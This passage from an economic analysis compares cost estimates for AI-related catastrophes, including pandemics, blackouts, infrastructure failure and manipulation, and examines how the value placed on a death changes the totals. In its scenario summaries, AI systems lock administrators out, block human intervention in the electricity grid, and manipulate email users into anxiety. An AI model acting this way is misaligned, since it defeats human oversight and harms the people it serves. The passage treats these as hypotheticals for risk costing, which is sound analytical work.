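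Figures for a single event may also count different losses. Stix and colleagues count the value of lives lost in their larger pandemic but the economic damage from their smaller one. The closest match in the table is between their figure for the smaller pandemic and the Lloyd's average, which both measure economic damage. The two differ by only 6%, but this only weakly supports either figure, because Stix and colleagues used the cost of COVID-19 directly and Lloyd's drew partly on COVID-19 data.

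Righetti's average epidemic costs $23 trillion, of which only $1.4 trillion is lost output. It appears to cost more than the Lloyd's pandemic, but its output loss is about a tenth as large. Righetti's appendix also gives $9 trillion for the epidemic's 2.5 million deaths. That figure matches a value of $3 million per death plus lost output, so it may be left over from an earlier draft.

### One pandemic at several values

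Suppose a pandemic kills 20 million people, which is Righetti's figure for excess deaths from COVID-19 over three years.

| Value per death | Where it comes from | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Stix and colleagues, following Posner | $1 trillion |
| $580,000 | Average in Fan and colleagues | $11.6 trillion |
| $1.3 million | Lowest alternative listed by Righetti | $26 trillion |
| $3 million | Another alternative listed by Righetti | $60 trillion |
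| $8.75 million | Righetti's main estimate | $175 trillion |
| $10 million | Jones | $200 trillion |
| None, output only | Lloyd's | $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion |

(Dividing Righetti's rounded $100 billion by 12,000 deaths gives $8.3 million each, which would make the loss $166 trillion. His stated value is $8.75 million.)

Lloyd's doesn't publish a death toll, so its range only roughly matches this event. Righetti's estimate of about $570,000 of economic damage per death gives $11.4 trillion for 20 million deaths, which is within Lloyd's range.

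At $50,000 per death, the lives lost are worth less than the lowest output loss in the Lloyd's range. At $10 million, they are worth 5 to 27 times the output loss. Analysts should therefore concentrate on modelling the economy if they use the low value and on the death toll if they use the high one.

### Exchanging assumptions

If each study used the other's value of a death, the results would be very different:

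- Stix and colleagues' lower toll: 2 billion deaths × $10 million = $20,000 trillion
- Righetti's added deaths: 12,000 a year × $50,000 = $0.6 billion a year

The first total is about 180 years of world output. Under the second, a safeguard that cost $1 billion a year would not be worth buying even if it removed all the risk that AI adds. At Righetti's own value, the same safeguard would be worth about 100 times its cost.

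Comparing the yearly cost of Stix and colleagues' larger pandemic with Righetti's estimate also requires a probability for that pandemic. The forecasts given earlier put the chance of an engineered pathogen killing more than a tenth of humanity at roughly 0.01% to 0.05% a year. They cover every cause, so if they are right, the chance that an AI system acting alone would kill 30% of humanity in this way is no higher. The table below uses these forecasts as the probability of the larger pandemic. It also spreads Jones's 1% extinction risk evenly over ten years and the whole world. The middle value per death, $1.6 million, is $10 million scaled down from US income to average world income.

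| | Expected deaths per year | At $50,000 | At $1.6 million | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, added by AI | 12,000 | $0.6 billion | $19 billion | $120 billion |
| Stix and colleagues, larger pandemic | 240,000 to 1.2 million | $12 billion to $60 billion | $0.4 trillion to $1.9 trillion | $2.4 trillion to $12 trillion |
| Fan and colleagues | 720,000 | $36 billion | $1.2 trillion | $7.2 trillion |
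| Jones | 8 million | $400 billion | $13 trillion | $80 trillion |

Stix and colleagues' headline figure is 1,200 times Righetti's. On a common basis, the pandemic they model costs at most 20 to 100 times as much per year as the attacks he models. But if each study keeps its own value per death, the attacks cost more, at $100 billion a year compared with $12 billion to $60 billion for the pandemic, because Stix and colleagues' lower value per death more than offsets their much higher death toll.

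Jones's row shows how applying a US value per death to the whole world inflates the total. He calibrates his model to the United States, where removing a 1% risk over ten years is worth about 12% of annual output. If every death worldwide were valued at $10 million, removing the same risk would be worth $80 trillion a year, or 72% of world output. Scaling the value per death to world income brings the figure back to about 12%.

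### Whose value of a death

A US value per life has strong evidence behind it and suits a US agency deciding how much Americans should pay for their own protection. But applying it to poor people assumes they would pay sums they never could. A pandemic that kills 20 million people worldwide gives the average person a 0.25% risk of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $25,000, which is 27 years of output per head in a low-income country.

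The economists W. Kip Viscusi and Clayton Masterman take a US value and adjust it to each country's income. The simplest version assumes that people everywhere would give up the same share of income for the same reduction in risk. Applying it to the World Bank incomes that Righetti lists, with US output per head at $86,000, gives:

| Country group | Output per head | Share of world population | Value per death |
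|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | $920 | 9% | $107,000 |
| Lower-middle income | $2,196 | 43% | $255,000 |
| Upper-middle income | $11,754 | 32% | $1.4 million |
| High income | $54,498 | 16% | $6.3 million |

The argument for these values is that they reflect what people would choose to give up. If the government of a poor country spent $10 million to prevent each pandemic death, it would have less money for clean water and clinics, which might save many more lives.

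With these values, the total depends on where people die. If the 20 million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, they would cost about $31 trillion. If they followed the pattern Fan and colleagues expect, with 71% in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, they would cost about $15 trillion. Many people would also find it unacceptable that an international fund using these values would put saving one person in a high-income country ahead of saving 50 people in a low-income one.

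The alternative is to give every death the same value. One figure Righetti lists, $3 million, comes from valuing a year of life at $100,000 and assuming that each victim loses 30 years. Another, $1.5 million, comes from valuing each of those years at four times average world consumption. Equal values suit an international body because it is choosing between people rather than spending each person's own money. This approach doesn't determine which value to use, though, and a value of $10 million has the affordability problem described above.

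Another way to get equal values is to weight the income-scaled values by assuming that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, as Righetti does when he discusses economic damage. Average world output per head is about $13,900, or 15 times that of a low-income country, so a dollar in a low-income country gets a weight of 15. This raises the value of a death there from $107,000 to $1.6 million. In a high-income country the weight is about a quarter, which lowers the value from $6.3 million to the same $1.6 million. This is probably the best single value for a worldwide estimate, since it is the same for every death and is tied to what the world can afford.

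GDP also gives more weight to the rich, so leaving deaths out does not avoid the dispute. North America loses the most in the Lloyd's scenario, at $3.2 trillion, but Lloyd's expects some countries in Africa, South America and South Asia to lose the most relative to the size of their economies. In Righetti's stylised example of a pandemic, everyone in the two poorer country groups loses 10% of their income and no one else loses anything. World output falls by only 0.8%, but the average person loses 5.2% of their income.

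### Totals larger than world output

If each death is valued at $10 million, 20 million deaths amount to a loss of nearly twice what the world produces in a year, although the victims are only 0.25% of humanity. Critics can reasonably object that nobody could pay that much.

The objection is weak when applied to expected yearly losses from small risks. At $10 million per death, removing the risk that Righetti attributes to AI is worth about $15 a year per person, which the average person could pay. The total is large only because 8 billion people face the risk.

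The objection is much stronger for a single catastrophe, which is why dollars in Jones's model become more valuable as people become poorer. Giving up half of a year's income then hurts as much as losing a whole year's income would if every dollar kept its present value. The most that someone would pay out of one year's income to avoid a risk of death is then:

share of income ÷ (1 − share of income) = risk × 116

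The 116 is $10 million divided by US output per head, so it expresses the value of a life in years of income. If people everywhere follow this rule, the world would pay:

| | 20 million deaths (0.25% risk) | 2.4 billion deaths (30% risk) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value per death, scaled to world income | $32 trillion | $3,900 trillion |
| Payment spread over ten years of income | $31 trillion | $865 trillion |
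| Payment from one year of income | $25 trillion | $108 trillion |

The adjustment hardly changes the total for the smaller pandemic, but it lowers the total for the larger one by a factor of 4 to 36. The lowest total, $108 trillion, is close to Stix and colleagues' $120 trillion, but this is a coincidence, since they made no such adjustment.

The larger pandemic kills 120 times as many people as the smaller one, but the adjusted payment from one year's income rises only about fourfold, because people can't pay more than they have. The adjusted totals are useful for setting a budget, but they are a poor measure of how much worse one catastrophe is than another, for which death tolls are better.

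### Costings of other AI catastrophes

Stix and colleagues also estimated the costs of ten scenarios that they did not classify as pandemics, including the four that end in human extinction. They based most of these estimates on analogies, as they did for the pandemics.

| Scenario | Basis of the estimate | Range | Central figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | Value of lives, and total world wealth | $487 trillion to $600 trillion | $543.5 trillion |
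| Economic disruption | Great Depression | None | $16.7 trillion |
| Infrastructure failure | Two hurricanes | $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion | $13.3 trillion |
| Conflict | Two estimates for a US-China conflict over Taiwan | $1 trillion to $10 trillion | $5.5 trillion |
| Blackouts | Value of undelivered electricity | $0.82 trillion to $3.69 trillion | $2.26 trillion |
| Manipulation | Medical costs of anxiety | None | $6.32 billion a year |
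| Theft by hacking | "Billions of dollars" in the scenario | $2 billion to $5 billion | $3 billion |

The extinction figure is the average of Posner's $600 trillion and the world's total wealth of $487 trillion, which would be lost if nobody were left to own it. The average comes to about $68,000 for each person alive today. Measuring extinction by wealth oddly implies that the loss of humanity would have counted for far less a century ago, when people owned less.

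In the infrastructure scenario, an AI security system locks administrators out of hospitals, ports and banks across the United States. Stix and colleagues compared this to a severe hurricane. Their higher figure is based on Hurricane Maria, which did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico, or 87% of the island's yearly GDP. The same share of US GDP is $25.4 trillion. For the lower figure, they scaled up the effect of Hurricane Sandy on 22 million people in New York and New Jersey to the whole country. The higher figure is 20 times the lower one, so the average of the two depends almost entirely on Maria. That average may well be too high, because hurricanes destroy buildings, while a software failure would leave most of them standing.

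In the blackout scenario, AI systems that manage the electricity grid cut off supplies and block human intervention. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5% to 15% of demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months. They valued each missing megawatt-hour at $10,000 to $15,000, the estimated cost to users of a long outage:

- lower figure = 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion
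- upper figure = 246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

Their appendix prints the lower figure as $0.82 billion, a misprint for $0.82 trillion. The multiplication gives trillions, and the average is stated as $2.26 trillion.

The conflict figure averages two estimates of what a US-China conflict over Taiwan would cost, 1% and 10% of world GDP. Both cover only the disruption to trade, so they omit the direct costs of fighting.

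The manipulation scenario involves an AI email assistant that gradually makes its users more anxious and distrustful. Stix and colleagues assumed that one more American adult in 100 would develop an anxiety disorder. These 2.74 million people would each incur an average of $2,305 a year in extra medical costs, for a total of $6.32 billion a year. The estimate leaves out the suffering itself and everyone outside the United States. This yearly cost is not directly comparable to the one-off losses, and over 20 years it would total $126 billion before discounting.

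The researchers estimate economic disruption by applying the 15% fall in world output between 1929 and 1932 to a single year of today's output. Their scenario describes "decades of economic dislocation", and they call their estimate extremely conservative. If output stayed 15% lower for twenty years, the undiscounted loss would be $334 trillion, nearly three times the figure for their larger pandemic.

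Lloyd's has estimated the cost of a cyberattack that disables a major financial payments system, though the attack need not involve AI. In a 2023 statement, it estimated an average loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. On its scenario page, Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. Even the lowest figure is more than 700 times the $3 billion in Stix and colleagues' hacking scenario, because they count only the stolen money. Theft moves money between people, so the loss to society could be smaller than the sum stolen. The modelled attack on nuclear power plants in the US terrorism programme falls between the Lloyd's and Stix estimates, at more than $240 billion.

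### Whether the ranking survives

Stix and colleagues put a dollar value on deaths for only two outcomes, extinction and the larger pandemic, which rank first and second. At $10 million per death, the deaths alone come to $80,000 trillion for extinction and $24,000 trillion for the pandemic. The pandemic would fall below the published figure for economic disruption only if each death were valued at less than about $7,000.

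A consistent comparison would count deaths in every scenario, and this could change the order of the rest. The table shows how many deaths would double each published figure:

| Scenario | At $50,000 per death | At $1.6 million | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic disruption | 334 million | 10 million | 1.7 million |
| Smaller pandemic | 288 million | 9 million | 1.4 million |
| Infrastructure failure | 266 million | 8 million | 1.3 million |
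| Conflict | 110 million | 3.4 million | 550,000 |
| Blackouts | 45 million | 1.4 million | 226,000 |

Leaving out deaths makes little difference in most of these scenarios if each death is valued at $50,000, but at $10 million it could omit most of the loss. If Stix and colleagues added the 14.9 million excess deaths of 2020 and 2021 at more than about $154,000 each, the smaller pandemic would cost more than economic disruption, assuming the disruption killed nobody. A war that killed 20 million people would cost $6.5 trillion at $50,000 per death, less than half as much as the smaller pandemic. At $10 million per death, it would cost about $206 trillion, more than the smaller pandemic's $163 trillion.

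The two Lloyd's scenarios make a fairer comparison because Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies produced both and measured both by lost GDP. The expected loss is $396 billion for the pandemic and $140 billion for the cyberattack, a ratio of 2.8. If the average pandemic also killed 14.9 million people and the cyberattack killed hardly anyone, adding the value of those deaths would raise the ratio to 3.0 at $50,000 per death, 7.8 at $1.6 million and 34 at $10 million. The pandemic ranks first at every value, but the choice of value would greatly change the advice to a government dividing its budget between the two risks.
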